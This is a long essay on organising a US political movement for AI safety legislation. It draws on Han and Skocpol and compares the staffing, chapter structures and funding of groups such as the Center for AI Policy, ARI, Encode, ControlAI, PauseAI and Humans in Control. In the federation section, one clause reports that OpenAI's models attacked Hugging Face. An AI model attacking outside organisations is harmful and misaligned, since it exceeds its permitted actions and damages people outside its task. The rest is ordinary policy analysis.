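Mobilising means asking many people to take one action, such as signing a petition, while organising means training some of them to lead and recruit others over time. This distinction is central to the political scientist Hahrie Han's 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. She defines mobilising as activating people who are already motivated, and organising as building the motivation and skills they will need later (Scholars Strategy Network's *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015) quotes both definitions). She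 calls groups that do neither "lone wolves", which rely on information such as legal briefs and research reports.

An AI group that gets 10,000 people to email Congress has mobilised them. It begins to organise them if it then phones 500 of them, invites them to meet, and teaches 50 to run their own meetings. Organising takes far more staff time per person than mobilising alone, and may produce fewer emails for the first few months.

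Han wanted to know why some local chapters get far more people involved than others. A chapter in San Francisco can recruit environmentalists more easily than one in rural Alabama, so comparing chapters in such different places would mostly measure the effect of location. So she chose pairs of chapters that belonged to the same national association, worked on the same issue and drew on similar people in similar places, but differed in how active their members were. She studied six pairs over two years, three in an environmental association and three in an association of doctors, and disguised the names of both associations.

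*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary of the book with long extracts, describes how active chapters differed from less active ones. In the environmental association, all three active chapters combined politics with social events such as dinners and bike rides, and none of the less active chapters did. The active chapters also asked volunteers to plan events as well as attend them. At one less active chapter, a staff member did most of the advocacy and gave volunteers simple instructions. Two of the active chapters formed teams with a definite goal and end date, while standing committees could continue for years without clear direction.

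The most active chapters used online alerts to find large numbers of people, then telephoned some of them and drew them into harder tasks. At one phone bank, volunteers spent up to half an hour eating and talking before they made any calls, and a man who had finished his call list stayed to keep the others company.

With only twelve chapters, it is hard to tell cause from effect. The less active chapters may have stopped holding social events because nobody came. Han's field experiments partly deal with this problem because she controlled what members received. In *How Do Effective Associations Spur Citizen Engagement?*, new members who got a special welcome message were more than twice as likely to take part in something else as those who didn't. That is a large effect for one message, but it concerns small next steps and doesn't show whether members will still be active in five years.

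The research also measures participation rather than whether laws pass, and a chapter with many enthusiastic volunteers could still lose every vote. Joy Cushman, an organiser who admired the book, pointed out in the Scholars Strategy Network series that the doctors and environmentalists it studied were probably mostly white and middle class, so the methods might work differently with other groups. The people who now attend meetings about AI are probably mostly white and middle class too.

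In *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), Andrews, Ganz and colleagues studied many more groups: the 343 local groups and 62 chapters of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. They measured how well each one engaged its members, trained leaders and won recognition from local officials and the press. Money and a favourable local setting helped less than many researchers would expect. Groups did better when their activists were more committed and their leaders worked independently, though this is also a correlation.

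The Sierra Club had about 750,000 members and about 12,500 leadership posts to fill, or one for every 60 members. At that ratio, the 2,500 people in an average House district who may care most about AI would need about 40 leaders. Organising takes years mainly because a group has to find and train leaders and replace those who leave.

Han (2013) argues in *Civic Associations and Political Activism in Health & Environmental Politics* that associations invest deeply in activists only when their strategy forces them to. An AI group with a large grant and good contacts in Congress can achieve a lot without members, and may not realize it needs them until it loses a vote.

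### How federations gave way to professional staff

Large membership groups once trained leaders routinely. Many of these groups were federations, in which local chapters belong to state bodies and those belong to a national one, much like the levels of American government. In 1955, more than two dozen federations each enrolled at least 1% of American adults, according to *Voice and Inequality*, Skocpol's 2004 account of their decline. The largest had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, and each chapter needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders every year, so a single federation could need around 200,000 volunteers to hold office.

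Federations were also good at lobbying because they had members in nearly every legislator's district. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, drafted the 1944 G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education. The Fraternal Order of Eagles, a social club, campaigned for Social Security.

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, groups run by professionals largely replaced the old federations. The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, but many of the new ones had no chapters, and some had no members. Skocpol gives several reasons for the change. Most of the old federations excluded Black people and separated men from women, so younger Americans avoided them. More women took paid jobs and had less time to run meetings. The Vietnam War divided educated young people from the older men who led the veterans' groups.

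Congress hired thousands of expert staff, and advocacy groups hired their own experts to talk to them. With foundation grants and direct mail, founders no longer needed dues from local members. By 1990, an organiser could build a national group by opening an office near Congress and buying a mailing list, instead of travelling from town to town as organisers had to in 1900.

Skocpol thinks educated elites led this change. Between the 1920s and 1960, at least four-fifths of Massachusetts state senators listed membership in a fraternal, veterans' or similar group. After 1965, senators listed advocacy groups and non-profit boards instead.

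The new groups took up political causes that the old federations had ignored, and they often knew more about policy. But they gave ordinary people fewer chances to learn how to run a meeting or persuade a neighbour. Skocpol found exceptions mainly among conservatives, including the NRA and the National Right to Life Committee. Conservatives felt shut out of Washington in the 1960s and 1970s, so they had more reason to build chapters across many congressional districts.

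AI safety groups have mostly followed the professional model, hiring researchers and lobbyists first and recruiting members later, if at all. This was a sensible way to begin when few people had heard of the problem, but it leaves the groups with few members in Republican states, where conservative federations already have chapters.

### Decades of organising and the speed of AI

The table shows how long each of the three groups took to win a main law. The NRA's count starts in 1975, when it set up its lobbying arm, because it spent most of its first century on shooting. The last column applies each group's interval to an AI movement that began in 2023, the year of the open letter on pausing AI.

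| Group | Start | Main law | Years | Same interval from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | 1893 | Eighteenth Amendment, 1919 | 26 | 2049 |
| NRA | 1975 | Firearm Owners Protection Act, 1986 | 11 | 2034 |
| MADD | 1980 | National drinking age, 1984 | 4 | 2027 |

Moms Demand Action waited nearly ten years for a major federal law, close to the NRA's wait. The table includes only groups that succeeded. Most single-issue groups never win a major federal law, so the typical wait is longer than the waits in the table.

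AI changes much faster than this. If Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of this decade is right, only a movement as fast as MADD would get a law passed in time. If dangerous systems arrive in the 2040s instead, the NRA's pace would be fast enough, but the League's probably would not.

California and New York both passed frontier-safety laws in 2025. By that measure, the AI campaign is ahead of the League, which was struggling to pay its leaders two years after it began. But passing those laws doesn't show that voters will still defend them in 2035.

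### Can a crisis or an existing network save time?

Campaigners who think they have only a few years often reply that a crisis can speed up change that would otherwise take decades. The history of prohibition partly supports them. The First World War helped the states ratify prohibition in thirteen months, and the Depression helped to end it. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, founded in 1929 to oppose prohibition, soon claimed more than a million members, and repeal came within five years of its founding.

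A crisis doesn't always help the side that has organised longest. The Anti-Saloon League still had churches, staff and experience in 1930, but hungry voters cared more about brewery jobs than about the League's advice. An AI disaster could similarly lead people to demand audits, or to demand a faster race with China if officials blamed a Chinese model.

Working through existing organisations is a more dependable way to save time. The League did this with churches, and Health Care for America Now did it with unions and community groups. AI campaigners could try the same with the organisations that signed the Pro-Human Declaration, but they would first have to create a shared belief. Wheeler only had to turn one into votes, because many Protestant ministers had preached against drink for decades before he asked for their help.

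Barack Obama's presidential campaigns show how quickly a volunteer network can grow with enough money and attention. By 2012, 30,000 volunteers were leading 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers in total, Han told Good Authority. The campaign had spent about five years building this network, training volunteers and holding them to account instead of just sending them messages. It also had a famous candidate and a fixed election day. Most volunteers stopped after each election, so the network was much better at winning elections than at defending laws afterwards.

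The campaign had about one leader for every 73 volunteers. If a serious AI accident brought 100,000 people to a safety group in one month, the group would need nearly 1,400 leaders to give them the same attention. Without those leaders, most of the newcomers would get only an email and a petition, and many would leave before a committee held its first hearing. A group that expects a crisis therefore has to train its leaders while AI is out of the news.

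## The staff who turn public support into a bill

A volunteer leader can fill a senator's waiting room with constituents, but she probably can't write a statute or work out which committee members might vote for it. Paid staff do that, and passing an AI safety bill takes four kinds. Public policy staff draft bills, track them and negotiate with congressional offices. Technical policy staff turn knowledge of AI systems into legal definitions, thresholds and tests. Communications staff get the issue into the press, and organisers recruit constituents and prepare them to speak to legislators.

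The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory audits from 2023 to 2025, is the best-documented attempt to build such a team. Its director, Green-Lowe, thought two lobbyists needed at least five specialists to support them: a public policy expert, a technical policy expert, a communications director, an organiser for ordinary constituents, and an organiser for influential allies. With a manager and someone to run the office, the team would have at least nine people.

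### One audit bill, four jobs

Suppose a group wants a law that bars companies from releasing a frontier model until an independent auditor has approved it. The public policy staff start by looking for sponsors, ideally a Republican and a Democrat on the committee that will handle the bill. Finding them depends heavily on whom the staff already know. Encode's *Director of Federal Affairs* is an advertisement for a job at an AI advocacy group, paying $175,000 to $210,000. The job requires someone who can build relationships with committee staff and spot when a defence or spending bill might carry the group's proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has advertised for someone to manage its relationships with Republican offices (*Director of Government Affairs*).

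Once a member agrees to sponsor the bill, the policy staff help her office describe what the bill should do, and Congress's lawyers turn the description into formal text. The policy staff then check the text for gaps. For example, a bill would achieve very little if it let a company choose its auditor and switch to another when the first one failed its model.

They also count votes. On a committee of 50, they might find 20 members in favour, 18 against and 12 undecided. The bill needs 26 votes, so six of the undecided members have to vote for it. Organisers use the list of 12 names to decide where to look for constituents, and communications staff use it to decide which newspapers to call.

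A campaign without public policy staff can attract attention but have nothing to ask for. Green-Lowe thinks this happened in spring 2023, when warnings from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress. The safety movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to support one, and the opportunity passed.

The technical policy staff have to decide which models the bill covers. A threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is easy to check, because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount they need halves every year, after three years they can match the performance of a model that was at the threshold using an eighth of the computing, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law won't apply. A test of what the model can do would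 track the danger more closely, but nobody can run it until the model exists. The Center's model legislation used computing thresholds and set up an office to keep them up to date.

The word "release" is also a problem, because a company could use a dangerous model for its own research for a year without releasing it. An audit due only before release would then come too late. A lawyer who doesn't follow AI development could easily miss this.

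Technical staff also answer questions, many of them basic. In early 2025 Green-Lowe's team met a member of Congress who did not know that people can't normally look inside a language model and read why it gave an answer. An office that understands this has a better reason to want outside testing. If the group has nobody who can explain it, the office may ask a company's lobbyist, who may also argue that the company's model should be exempt.

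Communications staff try to reach legislators and their aides through the news they already follow. Reporters quoted or featured the Center 46 times in under two years, in outlets including *Politico*, *Time* and Fox News. Green-Lowe found that aides who had seen the Center in the news were more willing to meet with it and took its proposals more seriously. For the audit bill, staff might help a hospital director write an article for the main newspaper in an undecided member's district, timed to appear the week before the committee votes. ARI's *Policy Communications Manager* describes a job like this, combining press work with government affairs and policy.

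If nobody works with reporters, opponents get to describe the bill first. When the Center started, much of the coverage of AI safety groups was about the billionaires who funded them. Green-Lowe says patient work with reporters shifted the coverage to the groups' proposals. He made the claim in an appeal for donations, and coverage might have improved anyway as AI became more capable.

Organisers find constituents in the 12 undecided members' districts and arrange for them to meet the member or her staff. Mass email is a poor substitute. ControlAI has 180,000 people on its mailing list, and about 2% of them contact a legislator when asked, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). That is 3,600 messages, or about eight per House district on average if every subscriber lives in the United States.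 An organiser who finds 20 people in each of the 12 districts needs only 240 in total, and each office hears from more than twice as many constituents.

The Center went without some of these roles and lost credibility as a result. Legislators' offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, but it had assigned nobody on its staff to find out. One of the most common questions in its meetings was what some other group thought of the proposal, because legislators want to know who will fight a bill before they decide whether to spend time on it.

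### The Center for AI Policy

The Center began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It hired its first professionals that winter, and most of the volunteers left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe joined to write legislation but also ended up managing staff, recruiting, and writing funding applications. The team didn't reach its full size of ten until January 2025 and averaged about six full-time staff over its life.

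By then it had people in all four roles. Its three government relations staff included a former legislative director for a Florida Republican and a former technology adviser to a California Democrat. On the policy team, a computer scientist worked on thresholds and a former management consultant estimated what the rules would cost. The Center's estimate was around $1 billion a year for the whole industry. A veteran of John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign ran communications, and a community organiser with more than ten years' experience built the volunteer network.

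The Center had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Its 406 meetings average about 53 a quarter, enough to see one congressional office in ten. Green-Lowe writes that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. At that average, this was probably true only for a short list of important offices, or only near the end, when the team was larger.

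Those meetings led three senior members' offices to accept the Center's edits to draft bills, which included giving a safety office more power and protecting safety officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe doesn't name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted its support in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. In 2025, the Center sent congressional offices 15 proposals for the defence and spending bills.

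The Center's most ambitious product was a complete model law, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and rewrote a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The new version relied on private auditors, but a small government office could block an AI model if it found the audit inadequate. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has a similar structure, with private verifiers and a federal official who can suspend a model. Nothing in the public record shows that the Center helped make this idea familiar, though it may have.

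The Center had just begun organising. In February 2025, it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to show congressional staff what AI could do, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits. The network had grown to 25 colleges by May. The Center planned to add teachers, firefighters and social workers, and to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but it closed before then.

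It closed because it ran out of money. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in the bank and was spending $133,000 a month. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, and Green-Lowe's main difficulty had been finding people to hire. Then its funding fell by more than half, and most of the large funders of AI safety work turned it down. Green-Lowe says none of them gave him a specific criticism. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard unfavourable things from third parties.

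People who knew the funders gave a former employee of the Center a less flattering explanation. They thought the Center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked important skills, including technical ones. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. But nobody the former employee spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good.

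Both explanations could be true. Funders do seem to hold lobbying groups to a higher standard than research projects, because a bad lobbyist can turn a party against the whole subject, which is worse than the money wasted on a bad paper. But they haven't stopped funding lobbying, since ARI has grown to 36 people. ARI had also become known for more moderate bills, such as funding for the government's standards agency, while the Center openly asked for binding rules. Two groups are too few to show whether funders preferred ARI's management or its message.

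The closure was especially damaging because the Center had planned to have a bill ready for a crisis, along with people whom congressional staff trusted. When Congress became alarmed in September 2026, the Center had been closed for more than a year, and any aide who remembered it had no one there to call.

### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe thinks the Center's troubles were part of a wider mistake. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series from 2025, he argues that people worried about AI fund too much policy research and too little work to get policies adopted. As his main evidence, he counts the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

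He worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. Anyone whose title was researcher, fellow or policy analyst counted as a researcher, and anyone in government relations, communications or engagement counted as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors and students, people doing technical work on AI safety, and anyone who wanted to leave decisions about AI entirely to companies. He has not published the list of names, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on catastrophic risk.

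Some of his exclusions may make the ratio too low. He omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and British institutes such as GovAI, whose research American policymakers can also use. He also left out his own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs soon, and this raised the ratio. Counting all ten as advocates would have made it about 3.1.

Many researchers also talk to policymakers. Green-Lowe accounted for this by assuming they all spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. That adds about ten advocates, removes about 20 researchers, and lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to roughly 2.8.

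He argues for more advocates because research affects the law only when somebody takes it to a legislator. Another researcher is almost useless without enough advocates, just as a second surveyor is almost useless to a builder with one carpenter but very useful to a builder with 500. He ranks work by its distance from passing a law. Lobbying is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on a proposal is three, and general theory is four. He thinks most governance research is three or four steps away.

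A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the argument assumes. Suppose a movement has *A* advocates and *R* researchers, and its output is *A* × *R*ᵇ, where *b* measures how much research helps each advocate. Adding one advocate raises output by a fraction 1/*A*, and adding one researcher raises it by about *b*/*R*. If the total number of people is fixed, output is highest when these fractions are equal, so *R*/*A* = *b*.

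Nobody has measured *b*. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes each advocate about 41% more effective, and the best mix is two advocates for every researcher. The movement Green-Lowe counted could then double its output by moving about 116 of its 258 people from research to advocacy. The actual ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would be best only if doubling the number of researchers made each advocate about 12 times as effective, which is hard to believe.

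The model leaves out several things that favour research. A paper on auditing from 2023 can still help an advocate in 2027, while a lobbyist's friendship with an aide loses most of its value when the aide changes jobs. A young field may therefore do well to start with a lot of research and hire advocates later. Green-Lowe accepts this but thinks the field is past that stage.

A study of thresholds may also help California, the European Union and the companies' own safety teams, while a lobbyist in Washington works only on federal policy. If half the researchers' work served other audiences, the ratio that matters for American advocacy would fall from 3.6 to about 1.8. That would still be too high if *b* is 0.5, but it might be about right if research matters more than that.

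Another objection is that a movement with many lobbyists and few experts might pass a bad law. For example, the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but never lower it, an error that a technical reader should catch before a sponsor introduces the bill. This risk is a good reason to employ people who can draft and check bills, and Green-Lowe himself would have 10% to 20% of the field do drafting and similar work. It is a much weaker reason to pay for general theory.

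Advocates can also do harm, but the model assumes that each one helps. A lobbyist who treats AI safety as a progressive cause could lose one of the four Republican senators the bill needs. Green-Lowe says about four hours of training is enough to stop people comparing AI to climate change or Covid in front of Republicans. That may be enough for a first meeting, but it won't teach anyone when to give up a clause to save a bill, which takes experience that few researchers have. Someone who chose a career of reading and writing alone may also make a poor lobbyist, yet the model treats researchers and advocates as interchangeable.

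Green-Lowe is probably right that another good advocate would have been worth more than another researcher in 2025. We can't tell from his count how many more advocates the movement needed. He also had trouble finding good ones, and spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee.

### Who the groups employ in 2026

The main advocacy groups have grown since then. The table sorts their staff by job title, with the Center's last team for comparison. It uses ARI's *Team* page from November 2026, Encode's staff list from July and ControlAI's *About Us* page from May. Titles are a rough guide, because people in small groups do several jobs.

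| | Center for AI Policy, 2025 | ARI | Encode | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, research and legal | 3 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Government affairs and briefings | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Communications and campaigns | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Organising and coalitions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leadership, operations and other | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total names | 12 | 36 | 10 | 9 |

The Center's total is 12 because it includes a communications director who had just left and an outside contractor.

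ARI has the largest team of the four. Its president is Brad Carson, who also leads the Public First super PACs, and its senior lobbyist is a former chief of staff to Amy Klobuchar, one of the senators in this autumn's talks. By Green-Lowe's rules, its 17 policy staff would mostly count as researchers and ten others as advocates, or about 1.7 researchers per advocate. This ratio can't be used to update his figure for the whole field, because it leaves out the think tanks where many of the researchers work.

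Organising is the emptiest row in the table. ARI's only entry there is a coalitions director, who works with other organisations, and none of its staff has a title that suggests running local groups. This fits how ARI has worked so far, through petitions and joint letters. It can show Lori Trahan 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts, but it may find it harder to bring 20 of the signers to her district office.

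No one at Encode has a communications or organising title, yet the group worked on both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This is weak evidence that a group can do without those two of the four roles, because Encode worked in coalitions, where other groups could supply members and publicity, and a state legislature has far fewer offices to cover than Congress. Encode also hired an experienced California director, Seve Christian, who had spent seven years on the legislature's staff and was the lead aide on SB 53. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May that political advocacy is among the most neglected ways to make AI go well.

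The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, also chose an insider as its executive director. Varun Krovi was a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and worked on the law that subsidises American chip factories, according to the group's *Action Fund Team* page.

ControlAI, by contrast, will hire beginners. Miotti and colleagues describe a process with numerical targets clear enough for a new graduate to follow. In Canada, one employee with no policy background briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings followed. This is good evidence that a beginner can get meetings and explain a danger, but weaker evidence that a beginner could negotiate the definition of a covered model with a committee's lawyers, which takes different skills.

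ControlAI was still hiring some of its first American staff in May, including someone to lobby Republican members of Congress and the national security community, according to its job advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026). With $50 million a year, it would employ about 18 people to brief Congress, six for state legislatures and six to run advertising, along with teams in other countries. It thinks the 18 could meet every member of Congress within three to six months. By its own account, roughly one employee briefed 18 members in five months, though another report says it took nine. Even at the faster pace, 18 people would need more than eight months to meet all 535 members, and those who haven't yet agreed to a meeting are probably harder to see.

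Miotti and colleagues estimate that this budget would give them about a 10% chance of winning an international ban, though they say the figure is mostly gut feeling. A commenter in the discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* complained that they don't explain why their estimate for a larger budget is 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. What the staff would do each month is a better basis for donors to judge the plan because it is easier to check.

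PauseAI US relies most on volunteers. Its executive director is Holly Elmore, according to PauseAI. Volunteers lead its local groups for five to ten hours a week, as the 2025 notice *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* explains. By autumn 2025 it had more than 15 local groups, and its staff and volunteers had held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. It has the local structure that ARI lacks, but far fewer people to draft a bill.

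Friends of the Earth was more than 30 years old when it began its campaign for a British climate law, and it had both lobbyists and a network of supporters who wrote to their own representatives. ARI's 22 policy and government affairs staff already outnumber the people who lobbied Parliament in that campaign, though they have a larger legislature to cover. ARI doesn't have a comparable network of supporters.

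### A staff of ten and a staff of fifty

A new Washington office for AI safety legislation could divide its staff as follows. These numbers are judgements based on what the Center lacked and what the existing groups still lack.

| | Staff of 10 | Staff of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 3 | 14 |
| Technical policy | 2 | 6 |
| Communications | 1 | 7 |
| Organising | 2 | 16 |
| Management, fundraising and operations | 2 | 7 |

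In the smaller office, the three public policy staff would be two lobbyists and a lawyer to draft bills. The director should first hire a lobbyist who has worked for Republicans, because the votes a safety bill lacks in the Senate are Republican.

Two lobbyists should focus on 60 of the 535 offices in Congress: those of the bill's sponsors, the committee leaders and the undecided members. If each lobbyist holds five meetings a week for 45 weeks, they will have 450 meetings in a year. That is less than one per office across all of Congress, but seven or eight per office across 60, enough for an aide to remember their names and call them when a draft changes. One of the two organisers would look for constituents in those members' states and districts, and the other would look for the sheriffs, pastors and employers whom the members already trust.

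Two of the ten staff should be technical, because people blamed the Center's failure partly on a lack of technical knowledge, and a single expert would have nobody to catch her mistakes. One should know how companies train and test models, and the other should have written rules for a regulator or standards body. Neither needs to do original research, since other organisations already produce plenty.

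One communications director is enough at first, because the office needs to reach readers in only a few dozen places. The office's director should not also be its only fundraiser, as Green-Lowe was until October 2024.

An office of 50 should expand some teams more than others, rather than multiply each of these numbers by five. The technical team only needs to triple, to six people, because one good definition of a covered model serves every congressional office. The six could then split the work between hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the way auditors test for each. The number of organisers grows from two to 16, because constituents influence only their own representatives and every extra district means more organising.

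Ten of the 14 public policy staff would lobby Congress, and half of those ten would have experience in Republican politics. Two would draft legislation. The last two would follow the Commerce Department, which would write most of the rules after a law like the FRONTIER Act passed. Many campaigns let their staff go at that stage. The seven communications staff could include people who work with local newspapers, conservative radio, religious media and the national press.

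The office should grow slowly. At 80 hours per hire, recruiting 40 more people would take one person nearly two years of full-time work, and the Center's history shows the risk of filling jobs faster than a group can find the right people. At the Center's cost of about $160,000 per employee, ten staff would cost $1.6 million a year and fifty would cost $8 million. Both figures are probably too low, because Green-Lowe says his salaries were well below the market rate. A director with money for 50 people for one year would do better to hire 25 for two, since a bill introduced in January 2027 may not reach a final vote until late 2028.

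Even 16 organisers can't recruit in all 435 districts, so they should start in the states of the undecided senators. Their main job there would be to find and train the volunteers who run local chapters.

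## Chapters, legal form and money

Volunteers can run a local chapter only if they know which decisions are theirs. A campaign can make every decision in a central office that writes to a list of supporters, or it can join self-governing chapters in a federation. It can also use what organisers call a snowflake, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders to recruit and lead their own teams. AI groups have tried all three structures, and the choice affects what a movement costs and who can pay for it.

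### A central office with an email list

Central office staff choose the bill, write the message and decide when to send it. Supporters can answer, ignore it or unsubscribe. The office can therefore change its demand overnight without asking anyone.

It can also grow as fast as it can pay for publicity. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown and is promoted by video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels this autumn. The form asks for an email address and a postal code, so staff can write to signers again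 and sort them by district.

Most people on such a list do very little. If one in 200 of those 1.6 million viewers signs up, the office gains 8,000 subscribers. If 2% of them contact a legislator when asked, as ControlAI's subscribers do, the next appeal produces 160 messages, about one for every three House districts. The office can pay for another video, but its supporters in Omaha still won't know each other, so they will have no way to carry on if the office runs out of money.

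### A federation of chapters

In a federation, chapters make most decisions and the centre keeps a few. PauseAI Global describes itself as a network of local groups and chapters with a common mission, values and message. Chapters plan their own work but can't contradict these, and they pass important press requests to the centre. The centre can also withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*.

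Federations grow when existing groups start new ones. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new leader's city, helps run a first event and then adds the group to a monthly call. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and employs its own staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months. The whole federation had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries.

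The federation could not keep up with the people who wanted to join this autumn. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that about 100 people a week were volunteering for PauseAI after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. If one leader can look after ten newcomers, PauseAI needed 68 new leaders for that week's volunteers alone. The federation had already said in June that people were arriving faster than it could take them in.

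Chapters that make their own decisions also have to fund themselves, and some can't. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK estimated that the chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run. The global body had covered all of this but could continue only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had no funding arranged after that. The global body expected to run out of money in October.

A federation can also split, with both sides wanting to keep the name. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, and PauseAI has publicly withdrawn its support. A reader commenting on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* suggested that a funder could offer PauseAI US something in exchange for giving up the name, which implies that PauseAI had no easy way to reclaim it. Few congressional aides will know that the two groups have different boards, so each group will keep getting credit and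 blame for what the other does. A revocable licence to use the name prevents this only if the chapter signs it before a dispute begins.

Another risk of open membership is that someone dangerous may join. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the questions both groups faced in April after an attack on Sam Altman's home, because the suspect had been active on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI is committed to nonviolence, but it can't vet everyone who joins a public server. It has a better chance of noticing someone dangerous in a group of ten that meets every month.

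### The snowflake and Humans in Control

The snowflake model is named after its diagram, which shows an organiser in the middle linked to several volunteer leaders, each linked to a team. Marshall Ganz, who had organised farm workers in California, helped bring the model to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. Staff set the strategy and train the leaders, who decide how to carry it out locally. Unlike members of the old federations, members usually don't elect anyone.

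Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is the clearest attempt to use the model for AI. On 10 August Gates handed over to Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, helped organise the People's Climate March and has worked on presidential campaigns. Gates thought that building a volunteer organisation over several years was a job for someone who had done it before. The handover is a good sign, since founders often stay too long.

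The group is building teams in states that will probably vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, along with a national programme for volunteers elsewhere. It wants the next president to take executive action on AI safeguards in early 2029. In the longer run, it wants a verifiable international agreement that nobody will develop superintelligence without strong evidence that people can control it.

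Early primaries suit a small organisation. Presidential candidates spend months in places like New Hampshire answering questions in school halls and diners, and many have not settled on a position on AI. Twenty volunteers who keep attending these events could make every candidate in the state answer the same question several times, whereas in California they would be much harder to notice.

The plan does less for a bill in the next Congress, because the Republican senators whose votes the bill needs may not come from the early states. Executive action is also easy to undo, as Donald Trump showed when he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in 2025. But the next president will appoint the people who enforce any law that Congress passes before the inauguration, such as the secretary of commerce under the FRONTIER Act, so a promise made in New Hampshire could matter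 a good deal even if Congress acts first.

Humans in Control lists several ways it could fail. For example, in-person organising may be too slow for 2028, or people may turn up because of jobs or child safety and have no interest in loss of control. Its presentations try to connect these subjects, and the group could test whether this works by asking volunteers after three months what they would say to a candidate.

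Humans in Control's first national test was a day of action on 14 November, when volunteers were to give a presentation on AI risks in towns across the country. The group's *AI Reality Check* advertised a free session at the public library in Issaquah, Washington, and the group listed another on New Hampshire Public Radio's events calendar. No attendance figures seem to be public. The listings show that the group could find hosts in at least two states on opposite coasts, a modest achievement for an organisation less than a year old.

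The number of people who take on leadership and keep at it would be a better measure than attendance. Suppose 100 sessions drew 20 people each. If 5% of the 2,000 agreed to lead something and half of those were still doing it in February, the day produced 50 leaders, but the same attendance could have produced none. The group says the important questions are whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can work without close supervision, and that it is too early to tell.

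Humans in Control means to grow through its student programme. The founding team of student volunteers planned to start four campus chapters, beginning at the University of Virginia, each with about $2,000 for events and expenses. The organisation asked donors for at least $25,000 and ideally $75,000, which would pay for up to ten chapters. Existing staff would supervise the students, and if a chapter trained few leaders, its money could go to another campus.

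### PauseAI US and Encode

PauseAI US is older and reports more activity. It says it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. It had just over 15 groups in autumn 2025, so it has grown quickly. It resembles a snowflake more than a federation, because the national office trains the leaders and sets the campaigns. PauseAI US expects local work to fit the national strategy, according to the job notice *Local Group Leader*.

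The 5,000 calls and emails since the organisation began come to about 100 per group, or fewer than 12 per House district. The total misses some calls because for a long time volunteers had to report each one on an online form. The 194 meetings, nearly four per group, are more impressive.

Founding a group is also easier than keeping it going, and a count of groups founded includes any that have since stopped meeting. A better measure would be the number of groups that met last month with someone other than the founder in charge.

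Encode has moved the other way, from chapters towards a central office. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, while she was in high school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Students then set up chapters at their own schools. Its staff now work mostly on policy. Student chapters are energetic and cost little to run, but at a four-year college about a quarter of the members graduate every year. Humans in Control will have the same turnover in Virginia.

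### What a leader in every district would cost

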